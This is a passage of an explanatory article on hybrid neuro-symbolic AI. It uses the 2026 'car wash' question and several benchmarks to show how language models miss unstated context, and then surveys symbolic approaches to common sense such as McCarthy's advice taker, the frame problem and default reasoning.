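# Hybrid AI: combining symbolic context and common-sense knowledge with machine learning

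## Context, common sense and the two kinds of AI being combined

Hybrid AI, more often called neuro-symbolic AI, combines programs that learn patterns from data with programs that work from explicit facts and rules. One reason to combine them is that the answer to a question can depend on unstated context. For example, one question that spread on social media in February 2026 was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but that isn't stated in the question.

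Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, call the missing piece an "unstated feasibility constraint". When they change the purpose of the trip to buying a gift card at the car wash, walking becomes the sensible answer, although the distance and the two options are the same. Context means the circumstances, stated or unstated, that determine what a sentence means or which action is sensible. Common sense is the everyday knowledge about objects, people and events that speakers leave unsaid, together with the ability to apply it. Oltramari, Francis and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-symbolic Architectures for Context Understanding*, give examples from driving, such as knowing which roads ice over on a cold day and which streets fill with children after school.

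Some people who saw the car wash question blamed the person asking for leaving too much out. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that complaint and a reply from company researcher Marina Danilevsky, who says a chatbot that always asked what the user meant would drive people crazy. The complaint has some merit, since a deliberately unclear question proves little. But people leave this much out of most requests, and other people rarely notice.

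### Learning from data

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections that each carry a number called a weight. Training sets the weights. Take the smallest possible case, a network with a single unit that predicts from the length of a trip whether a person will drive. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wd + b))

where d is the distance in kilometres, p is the predicted probability of driving, and w and b are the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose that records of past trips have led to w = 2 and b = −2. For a trip of 3 kilometres the network gives p = 0.98, and for 50 metres it gives 0.13.

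Suppose we add one record of somebody who drove 50 metres to a car wash. The training program measures the error with a formula called a loss, here −ln p, which comes to 2.04. It then adjusts w and b slightly to lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of driving 50 metres rises from 0.13 to 0.14. It also rises for every other errand of that length, such as getting coffee, because this network has no input for the purpose of the trip. Real networks have far more weights and richer inputs, but they learn by the same cycle of prediction, loss and adjustment.

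A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the words "she drove her dirty car to the car", it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training raises the probability of the one that followed. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and to reason before it answers. What the model has learned about car washes is spread across its weights, and no one can look it up as they would in a list. A correction typed into a conversation does not change those weights; it only adds text for the model to take into account. Danilevsky notes that changing the weights takes another round of training.

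### Facts, rules and inference

A symbolic system keeps its knowledge in statements that a person can read and a program can manipulate. Two facts and two rules are enough for the car wash:

- Fact: the goal is to wash the car at the car wash.
- Fact: the car is at home.
- Rule: to wash a thing at a place, the thing must be at that place.
- Rule: if a car must be at one place and is at another, someone has to drive it there.

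The program matches the goal against the first rule and concludes that the car must be at the car wash. It then applies the other rule to that conclusion and the fact that the car is at home, and concludes that someone has to drive. Neither step uses the distance. If the goal is changed to buying a gift card, the program no longer concludes "drive", but it does not conclude "walk" either unless someone has also written a rule about short distances.

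This is deduction, which derives what follows from facts and rules. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) also describes abduction, which looks for the best explanation of an observation (a wet, shiny car has probably just been washed), and induction, which generalises from cases to a rule. Many symbolic systems store their facts in a knowledge graph, where each fact links two things by a named relation, such as (car wash, used for, washing cars). Others pass formal statements to a solver, a program that derives answers from them by fixed rules of inference or search. Within their domain, solvers can handle problems far too large for any person to work through. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) cites solvers that handle problems with millions of variables.

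Symbolic rules can be learned from data as well as written by hand. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes AnyBURL, a program that learns readable rules from a large biomedical knowledge graph. One such rule is that a drug which targets a gene associated with a symptom is likely to treat that symptom.

### What each does well and badly

Neural networks can handle input that is noisy, partial and hard to describe, such as photographs and ordinary prose, and nobody has to write down what a pedestrian looks like. Belle and Marcus (2026), who argue for hybrids in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, list several weaknesses: networks need a great deal of data, give little insight into how they reach an answer, can predict outcomes that violate a known constraint, do worse when conditions differ from their training data, and do not easily take in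 expert or common-sense knowledge. The last criticism fits the small, single-purpose networks of the 2010s better than a current language model, which has picked up a lot of everyday knowledge from text and can be given more through its prompt, although it may not apply that knowledge.

A person can check every step a symbolic system takes from statements to conclusion, and according to Scientific American, such systems apply general knowledge well to new situations. But supplying the statements is difficult. Belle and Marcus observe that a complete description is almost never available and that few statements about the world hold without exception. Images are even harder to describe. Even the black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels they use as an example can take 2^256 forms, and no one can write rules for pictures pixel by pixel.

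Oltramari and colleagues raise a problem that matters more for common sense. A symbolic system often cannot estimate which of its valid conclusions is likely or important. Given a few more rules about car washes, it could correctly infer that the car will get wet, that the driver will pay and that the tyres will turn, but none of this would help the person asking.

### Where symbols can enter

In a hybrid system, a trained neural network and an explicit symbolic component both contribute to the answer. The symbolic material can enter at six points, and some systems use several.

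- It can be extra input. A program looks up relevant facts in a knowledge graph and feeds them to the network along with the question. Oltramari and colleagues did this for quiz questions such as which connection to check when electrical equipment won't power on (the wires).
- Someone can write it into a language model's prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried adding the user's car model, location and parking status to the car wash question. This is the loosest form of hybrid, because the model receives the facts as more text and no program makes the answer agree with them.
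- It can go into the training objective. The developers add a penalty to the loss, so that training minimises (error on the data) + λ × (violation of the rule), where λ sets how much the rule counts.
- A filter can apply it to the network's outputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Context-Aware Human Activity Recognition* (2023), which concerns systems that infer what a person is doing, gives the rule that people seldom lie down in a public park when it is raining. A symbolic program works out which activities are consistent with the place and the weather, and the system can discard the rest.
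- It can form a reasoning layer above perception. The network turns a camera image into concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and rules derive from these that the car must stop.
- It can sit in an external solver. A language model translates a problem from ordinary language into formal statements, and the solver works out the answer.

These choices offer different guarantees. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a system to comply with a rule and enforcing the rule. A penalty in training only encourages compliance. The network may still break the rule in some cases if that improves its accuracy in others, and nothing guarantees its behaviour on new inputs. A filter or other decision layer can enforce the rule because it can reject or repair an output before anyone acts on it. Even then, the guarantee covers only the rule as written and depends on the network's output,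 so a rule against driving into pedestrians doesn't protect a pedestrian whom the network has classified as a shadow.

### Kautz's types, and the argument over code interpreters

Researchers have classified hybrids in many ways since the 1990s. The best-known scheme comes from a 2020 lecture by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who proposed six types, ordered roughly from loose to tight integration.

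| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary neural network takes symbols in and gives symbols out | A language model, with words at both ends |
| 2 | A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo, which searches a tree of moves and uses networks to evaluate positions |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic reasoner work side by side | NS-VQA, which answers questions about pictures |
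| 4 | Symbolic rules shape how a network is trained | A network that learns from problems solved by an algebra program |
| 5 | Rules become part of the loss function or the weights | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | A full symbolic reasoner operates inside a network | None that Kautz knew of |

The types overlap only partly with the six points of entry. A rule in the training objective belongs to type 5 and a reasoning layer above perception to type 3, while type 1 is broad enough to include every language model. Scaraggi and colleagues list several rival schemes and conclude that none is universally accepted. In *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, Schmid excludes systems built from separate, interacting modules from his own scheme because, he argues, all complex AI is now built that way.

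That disagreement now matters in practice because chatbots write and run code. OpenAI's Code Interpreter, for instance, lets ChatGPT write a program, run it and use the result. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of purely neural AI, counts this as neuro-symbolic. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argues that a system that calls code hands an important part of the work to symbolic AI, and he puts Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code in the same class. Chiatti and colleagues agree that the symbolic component can be any computer program, including a Python interpreter. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) also treats the code tools of OpenAI and Google as neuro-symbolic.

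Others require more than the ability to call a program. In *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) use what they describe as the original and stricter meaning, a principled integration of neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning. Their example is a rule that a mathematician is happy only if there is coffee or a publication. A network looks at a camera image of the department and gives a probability for each of the three conditions. The rule holds in seven of the eight combinations of true and false, and the system adds up the probabilities of those seven. This calculation combines logic with the network's learned probabilities, which a chatbot does not do when it runs a script. Belle and Marcus acknowledge in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver, but they do not settle the question.

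On the broad definition given above, a language model with an interpreter is a hybrid whenever the interpreter's result goes into the answer. We can infer little about common sense from this label, because an interpreter executes whatever program it receives and adds no facts about the world. If the model writes a program that compares walking time with driving time over 50 metres, the interpreter will return the correct number even though travel time is the wrong thing to compare. The label does matter for comparisons between systems. Marra and colleagues consider symbolic tools already central to the leading models, so anyone who compares hybrids with "purely neural" systems has to state whether the neural systems had tools enabled.

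### Four senses of robustness

Advocates of hybrid systems often promise robustness, meaning that a system's behaviour stays correct when something changes. But robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another.

The data a system receives in use may differ from the data it was trained on, as when a car trained in a dry city drives in snow. Engineers call this distribution shift. Marra and colleagues cite hybrids that learned to add short numbers and then handled longer ones better than neural systems did, and that applied what they had learned on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to versions with more disks. These results are encouraging, but in both cases the rules stay the same as the problem grows, whereas a driving system that moves to a country with different traffic laws must follow new rules.

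An adversary may also choose the change to cause a failure, for example by altering a few pixels of a road sign. Test designers can do something similar with questions. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,145 questions that each hide an impossible premise. They had a strong model attempt the candidate questions, rewrote those where it spotted the problem too easily, and selected ones that produced failures. They state that the set is meant to expose weaknesses and cannot show how often models fail in everyday use.

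Li and colleagues asked seven models the car wash question in six phrasings that changed the wording but not the meaning. Six of the models were robust to the rewording but wrong, preferring walking every time.

Finally, robustness can mean that a system does not violate stated rules. A filter has an advantage here because it can eliminate violations of any rule that a program can check, but it cannot ensure that the rule suits the situation. A filter that enforced "always drive to the car wash" would prevent all violations of that rule but would also make the gift-card buyer drive 50 metres instead of walking.

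## Why learning from data alone misses context and common sense

The car wash question started as a post on the social network Mastodon on 15 February 2026. A user who posts as Kévin had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. Jo reports that the question then drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, where people argued about whether language models can infer unstated prerequisites.

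Four days after the post, Wunderlich published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one interface. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 of the 53 correctly chose to drive. Over ten attempts, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Two models from Perplexity chose to drive, but their reasoning was no better. They argued that walking burns calories and that growing the food to replace them causes more pollution than the car. When Wunderlich repeated the test, one of the two made the same argument in every run but concluded "walk".

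Opper also had the polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. In Wunderlich's table, seven models did better than that and 46 did worse. Tang (2026) assumes in *BrainBench* that every human immediately sees the answer to a similar question about returning a rental car, but more than a quarter of the people polled got this one wrong. People who tap one of two buttons with nothing at stake may not read closely, so the figure probably reflects attention as much as common sense.

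Later models do better on the original question. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all recommended driving. An earlier model, Grok 4.3, recommended walking in one Opper session and driving in another. These are single answers, and Claude Fable 5 called the question "a classic trick question", which suggests the puzzle was in its training data. Questions that never went viral are a better test of whether models account for unstated requirements.

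### Training rewards any cue that works

The loss that guides training depends only on how well a network's predictions match the data, regardless of the reasons behind them. A network can therefore learn to rely on a cue that predicts the answer in training but fails elsewhere, which researchers call shortcut learning. In a well-known 2018 demonstration, the computer vision researcher Sara Beery and colleagues found that image classifiers did much worse on animals photographed in unfamiliar places. The classifiers could fail to recognise a cow on a beach, for example.

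A very small network shows how this happens. Suppose it has to tell cows from camels and has two inputs. The input s is 1 if the picture contains the shape of a cow and 0 if it doesn't. The input g is 2 if the background is grass and 0 if it is sand, the larger number standing for the fact that grass fills more of the picture than the animal does. The network computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁s + w₂g + b))

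where p is the predicted probability of a cow. In the training pictures every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. After each picture, the training program changes each weight in proportion to (y − p) × input, where y is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. Camel pictures leave both weights alone, because both inputs are 0. Cow pictures raise w₂ twice as much as w₁, because its input is twice as large. If both weights start at zero, w₂ will therefore always be twice w₁, however long training lasts.

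Suppose training stops at w₁ = 1.2, w₂ = 2.4 and b = −3. The network does well on pictures like those it learned from, giving a cow on grass a 0.95 probability of being a cow and a camel on sand 0.05. But it gives a cow on sand only 0.14, and a camel on grass 0.86. More training on the same pictures won't help, because none of them shows that relying on the grass is a mistake. Pictures of cows on sand would help, and so would a rule from outside the data that the background doesn't matter.

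Short distances may play the part of the grass in the car wash question. Most advice about nearby destinations sensibly favours walking, and Tang suggests that models have absorbed this pattern from millions of examples. Tang did not check this against any training data. Li and colleagues, however, measured how far distance drives the answer. For seven models with publicly available weights they calculated

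score = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to get coffee. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car wash score would stay below zero and would not change with distance.

No model's score ignored distance in this way. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored +8.4 for the coffee trip and +4.9 for the car wash. Even the lower score means odds of more than 130 to 1 in favour of walking. The model switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so the purpose of the trip had an effect, but only as one consideration weighed against distance. In all seven models, the car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee scores, and so did the scores for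 trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Its scores followed the same pattern as the others', but its initial preference for walking was weak (+0.9 for coffee 10 metres away), so a modest push towards driving was enough to reverse it. Anyone who asked it only the original question would have concluded that it understood why the car was needed. These measurements describe only the models' outputs, not their internal workings, and most of the seven models are small. When Li and colleagues varied other details, such as the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't do the job, most of the models gave the right answer at every value.

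A model can also reach the right answer because it habitually chooses the more cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday choices, each in two versions that differ by a few words at most. In one choice, changing a couch to a lamp removes the hidden requirement and reverses the sensible answer. They asked ten models each question seven times. A model's score is how often it chose the demanding option when it was needed, minus how often it chose that option when it wasn't. A model that ignores the requirement scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Results for half of the models and for the people who checked the questions are shown here.

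| | Chose the demanding option when needed | Chose it when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on the left-hand column alone and fourth on the difference. All ten made more mistakes by applying a requirement that did not hold than by missing one that did. The human figures are somewhat flattering because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

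Models still did worse on the car wash type of question, where the hidden requirement is that an object be present. Together they chose correctly 73% of the time on these questions, against 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. The average model chose to drive only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted. Li and colleagues tested the models as they stood in July 2026, five months after the original question spread.

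### People seldom write down the obvious

Training text states common sense less often than it applies, which makes shortcuts a bigger problem. People mostly write about what is unusual or interesting. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), showed how large this distortion is by counting words in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. People "were late" about 15 times as often as they "were on time". Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

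They call this mismatch between the world and what people write about it reporting bias, and trace it to two habits. Speakers try to say as much as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. People say "a blue pencil" but not "a yellow pencil", and when they say they bought a book, they don't add that they paid for it and then owned it. Speakers also choose topics that will interest others, so they write about murder more than breathing.

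Training pushes a language model towards how often things are mentioned in text, not how often they occur in the world. Symbolic systems have the same problem when their facts come from what people thought worth recording. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story that Cyc, a large hand-built collection of common-sense facts, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it only had facts about famous people from that period.

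People rarely write down some knowledge because they acquire it before they can talk. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include the facts that an object cannot be in two places at once and that people cannot walk through walls. The car wash question depends on facts of this kind. Few people have had reason to write that a car has to be at the car wash before anyone there can wash it.

Yet text often implies obvious facts. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "the tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. Gordon and Van Durme proposed searching for these sentences to extract the facts they imply. A language model's training text already contains enormous numbers of such sentences. This is probably one reason current models have far more everyday knowledge than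 the word counts of 2013 would suggest, so reporting bias alone can't explain the car wash failures.

The evidence that reporting bias still causes problems is stronger for images. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions used to train models that connect images with text. Someone who posts a photograph from a football match writes "at the game today!" without counting the people in it or saying who is standing to the left of whom. They estimate that in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images from the web, only 0.1% of captions describe where things are relative to each other, 0.1% describe what is absent and 0.2% describe what comes before or after.

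They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions and was trained on LAION. Larger models and more data did not improve results on questions about position or the order of events. They helped very little with negation and somewhat with counting, the skill that the captions covered best. The main versions scored between 11% and 13% on the negation questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. They tended to match a caption such as "a photo of a car that is not red" with red cars, because the "not" had little effect on the match. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that people everywhere leave out much the same things.

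Kamath and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needs no symbols. They had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions used for COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% said something about before or after. When the instructions asked for these details, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. In a small training experiment, a model given extra examples that included many counting questions improved modestly on counting, from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same number of ordinary examples raised its score to only 50.7%.

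Commercial models from 2024 already scored much higher than OpenCLIP. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 97.6% of the position questions and 97% of the before-and-after questions, but only 64.7% of those on negation. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from better captions. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion weights, scored 98.3% on position. The results count against the idea that more of the same data is enough, but they don't show that a network needs a symbolic component to learn what captions leave out.

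### Having a fact and failing to use it

A model may have the relevant knowledge and still not apply it. Jo put the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with no further instructions, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 95% of the trials. The follow-up question pointed to the mistake, but the model could not have used that hint without some knowledge that the car had to be there. In roughly a tenth of all the failures Jo recorded, the answer mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

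Wu and colleagues studied this on a larger scale with SaliTrap, their set of 1,145 questions that each hide an impossible premise among details that invite calculation. The impossibility takes one of four forms:

- A tool lacks a property it needs. One question asks how many trips it takes to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel.
- The setting stops something from working, as when a team wants to navigate by compass in a strong magnetic field.
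- The plan breaks the order of time or the limits of the body. Someone plans to study the day after tomorrow in order to raise the mark of an exam whose results are already out.
- An institution won't accept a substitute, such as amusement park tokens at a supermarket checkout.

The questions contain six numbers on average, such as prices, distances and walking speeds. To pass, a model has to point out the impossibility and not give a plan or result that ignores it.

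The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this for 54.8% of the questions. GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 44.5% and GPT-5.4 41.2%. The other eight models were below 30%, with MiniMax-M2.7 last at 8.8%. There were 207 questions on which all 12 models failed. Unsuitable tools were the hardest category for most of the models, though GPT-5.5 did better on them than on any other category.

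Questions with more numbers had lower pass rates, both overall and within each of the four categories. Wu and colleagues conclude that the numbers lead models to calculate. That is plausible, but they compared different questions rather than adding numbers to the same question, so the questions with more numbers may also have been harder in other ways. Li and colleagues have better-controlled evidence on a related point. They wrote three versions of each of 19 scenarios, varying the prominence of a misleading detail such as a short distance. Across 14 models, accuracy was 70% with the strong version, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

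In many of SaliTrap's failures, the model noticed the problem early but did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 did this on more than 40% of all questions. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models, removed the original task and its numbers, and kept one sentence describing the impossible premise. They then asked the models whether the premise was feasible and why. The models answered 90.1% to 96.5% of these cases correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the misleading framing suppresses knowledge the models have.

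The probe supports part of that conclusion. The models clearly had the knowledge in these cases, which isn't surprising because they had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. The probe leaves out the answers in which a model never objected, which made up 29% to 60% of all answers, depending on the model. It also picks out the one fact that matters, so the model doesn't have to do the hardest part of the task.

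Another version of the probe casts some doubt on the role of the framing. Wu and colleagues kept the original question but added a note that its premise might be impossible and a request to check this first. For three of the four models (GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1), this worked about as well as removing the framing, with 90% to 99% of the cases corrected. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse with the note (60.1%) than with the bare question (94.1%). A similar instruction also raised the scores of two models on the full set of questions.

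If a model already has a fact but doesn't use it, supplying the same fact again from a knowledge graph may change little. A hybrid system also needs a step in which either a symbolic program or the model applies the fact to the decision.

Because Wu and colleagues selected questions that caused failures, SaliTrap's scores do not estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use. The 12 models they tested include the four they used to select the questions. They used a language model to check whether the questions sounded natural, and few people would ask about moving sand in a funnel that "must remain open in its factory-default state". SaliTrap has no human baseline. It also does not include feasible versions of the same tasks, so a model could score well by objecting to every task with a plausible explanation.

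BrainBench is closer to ordinary conversation. Tang wrote 100 short questions in 20 categories. One category covers problems like the car wash question, and another includes questions such as whether to search the web for help when the internet connection is down. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, scored highest of eight models at 80.3%. GPT-4o and its smaller version scored lowest at 39.7%. Tang tested two models with and without extended thinking, and it raised their overall scores by only about three points and lowered their scores in some categories.

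Questions of the car wash type were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%. GPT-4o got none of them right, while Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking got 73%. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the tables show 300 answers per model, which is three runs, so each model's category score comes from only 15 answers. Tang also calls the questions trivially easy for people, but BrainBench has no human baseline, and the claim needs checking given the 71.5% in Opper's survey.

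The same model can score very differently from one test to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided 44.5% of SaliTrap's traps, answered 77.3% of BrainBench correctly without extended thinking, got all ten of Wunderlich's car wash runs right, and never missed a requirement that applied in CORE-100. Each score reflects one way of choosing questions, so none gives a general rate of common-sense failure.

### What the older tests measured

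The case for purely neural models rests partly on the history of common-sense tests. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd schema challenge, which a program should not be able to pass using word statistics alone. A typical question is what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. WinoGrande, from 2019, is a much larger collection of such questions. Other tests from the same period include HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene; Social IQA, on people's motives and reactions; and Physical IQA, on how to use objects.

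Larger language models learned to answer Winograd schemas from text, without hand-written rules about trophies or suitcases. Tang acknowledges that leading models now come close to human scores on most older common-sense benchmarks, and newer models have also improved on BrainBench, where GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o.

It is less clear how well a high score on such a test predicts performance on other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) examined this by ranking 23 models from six families on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA, and again on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or understanding an indirect request. It then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

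Scores on the common-sense tests predicted performance well on two of the eight tasks. One was a false-belief task, in which the model has to work out what someone thinks when they don't know that something has changed. Its correlation with WinoGrande was 0.88. The other, TRIP, was about whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. For most of the remaining tasks, the correlation was weak or depended on how Gevers and Daelemans calculated the score. For one task about what speakers imply, several of the correlations were negative by one measure. A model's rank changed by six places on average between a common-sense test and one of the eight tasks.

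The tests also did not predict best in their own subject areas. Social IQA, for instance, should be most useful for tasks about people's feelings and beliefs, but Gevers and Daelemans found no consistent pattern of this kind across the tests. General differences in quality between models could explain many of the correlations they found. None of the correlations remained statistically significant after they adjusted for model size, model family and scores on three tests unrelated to common sense, but with 23 models, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. In a separate check, they predicted each model family's results from those of the other five. Adding the common-sense scores explained 48% of the variation on false beliefs and 45% on TRIP, where size and the unrelated tests had explained almost none.

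Researchers have tried to repair the older tests by removing or rewording bad questions. Gevers and Daelemans examined four revised versions, and three ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was WinoWhat, which paraphrases WinoGrande's sentences. The rewording changed which models scored well, but it did not make the test a better predictor, since WinoWhat's correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35.

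The study covers only models with between 1 and 72 billion weights from older families such as Llama 3 and OPT, and none of the leading models of 2026. Some of its eight tasks are very small, including one with 31 questions and another with 60. Gevers and Daelemans also scored each model by the probability it gave to the possible answers, so the models could not reason before answering. Stronger models that reason first might show a closer link between the tests and the tasks. Until someone shows that they do, a developer who adds a knowledge graph to a model and gains a few points on Social IQA still has to test the system on its intended job.

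## Writing common sense and context down as symbols

Someone has to supply the facts and rules in a hybrid system, and researchers have been trying to write down common sense for programs almost since AI began. In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker. People would improve it by giving it facts instead of rewriting its code, and it would deduce the immediate consequences.

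His main example happens to involve walking to a car. Someone is sitting at a desk at home and wants to be at the airport. Slightly simplified, the premises are:

- The person is at the desk. The desk and the car are at home. Home and the airport are in the same county.
- Anything at a place is also in any larger place that contains it.
- A person can walk between any two points at home.
- A person who is at the car can drive it between any two points in the county.

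The program deduces that the person can walk from the desk to the car, because both are at home. It also deduces that a person at the car can drive to the airport, because the car and the airport are both in the county. The two actions together achieve the goal, so it recommends walking to the car first.

In the published *Discussion of the Paper*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel says that McCarthy's paper belongs in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He points out that a taxi might be cheaper, and that the right choice also depends on the time of the flight and the speed of the car. His main objection is that a machine with millions of facts would have to find the few that matter, and he doubts that any program could do this for every problem. McCarthy replies that he chose the example to study kinds of reasoning, not to solve a practical problem, and that once the conceptual difficulties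 were solved at this scale, adding complexity would be easy. The language models' failures on SaliTrap suggest that Bar-Hillel's objection has held up better than McCarthy's prediction.

### Saying what stays the same

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that even a simple plan needs a surprising number of premises. They tried to prove that a person could look up someone's telephone number, dial it and start a conversation. The proof failed because the premises did not guarantee that, after looking up the number, the caller would still have a telephone and the other person would still be at home.

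They could add a statement that looking up a number changes neither fact. But every action would then need a similar statement for every fact it leaves unchanged. With n actions and m facts that can change, that could take up to n × m statements. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 changeable facts would need close to 100,000. The frame problem is how to say what an action leaves unchanged without listing each unchanged fact.

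McCarthy and Hayes also thought of seven ways the call could fail. The page with the number might be missing, for example, or the telephone system might be out of order. They realised that the list could go on indefinitely. They suggested writing that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation and letting the program assume that it will, unless it has information to the contrary. They warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

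### Conclusions that a program can withdraw

In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion. If a set of premises proves that Tweety flies, it still proves it after someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. Default reasoning, also called defeasible reasoning, draws a conclusion that normally holds and withdraws it when an exception appears. The standard example takes three rules:

bird(x) and not abnormal(x) → flies(x)

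penguin(x) → bird(x)

penguin(x) → abnormal(x)

Suppose the program is given only the fact that Tweety is a bird. Nothing shows that Tweety is abnormal, so the program assumes that he isn't and infers that he flies. If we then add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the last rule makes him abnormal, the rule about flying no longer applies, and the program withdraws its conclusion. It would need another rule to infer that Tweety can't fly.

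McCarthy developed a precise version of this assumption, which he called circumscription. The program considers only those situations that fit its statements and contain no more abnormality than they have to, and it accepts whatever is true in all of them. The same method can be applied to the frame problem:

true(f, before) and not abnormal(f, action) → true(f, after)

Here f is any fact that can change. This one rule replaces the long list of things that stay the same, so the designers only need to write down what each action changes. McCarthy (1985) agreed with the AI researcher Drew McDermott that the frame problem in this narrow sense was "essentially solved".

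A year later, Steve Hanks and McDermott published a case in which the rule doesn't give the obvious answer. Someone has a loaded gun, waits a moment and fires it at a man called Fred. The obvious answer is that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, which involves one abnormal change, the end of Fred's life. But the program can also suppose that the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. That also involves only one abnormal change, so the program can't conclude that Fred is dead.

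Researchers later found several ways around this. Ray Reiter's, from 1991, uses one statement for each changeable fact and includes in it every action that affects the fact. The statement for the location of a car could be:

*The car is at place L after an action if and only if the action was driving it to L, or it was already at L and the action was not driving it somewhere else.*

This takes about m statements instead of n × m, and it correctly implies that the car stays where it is when its owner walks out for coffee. But it works only if the list of actions is complete, and this list omits towing the car.

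Defaults can also conflict. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The designers have to give one rule priority or accept that the program will reach no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist.

The ability to withdraw a conclusion matters most when circumstances change quickly. Stankovic (2026), in *Can (Should) We Incorporate Common Sense Into AI/ML Solutions?*, describes an assistant advising an emergency crew on a dizzy patient whose heart then stops. The assistant must immediately drop its earlier suggestions and make new ones. Stankovic considers defeasible reasoning essential for this and thinks it has received too little attention, but he leaves open how a program could resolve conflicts between rules quickly enough.

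### Statements that are true in a context

Some statements are true in one setting and false in another, though neither setting is an exception. Someone compiling traffic rules for driverless cars might write both "cars drive on the left" and "cars drive on the right". Adding the fact that a car can't do both creates a contradiction, from which a program using ordinary logic can prove anything.

McCarthy's solution, which he developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, was to make contexts into things that a program can name and reason about. He wrote ist(c, p) to mean that statement p is true in context c:

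ist(Britain, cars drive on the left)

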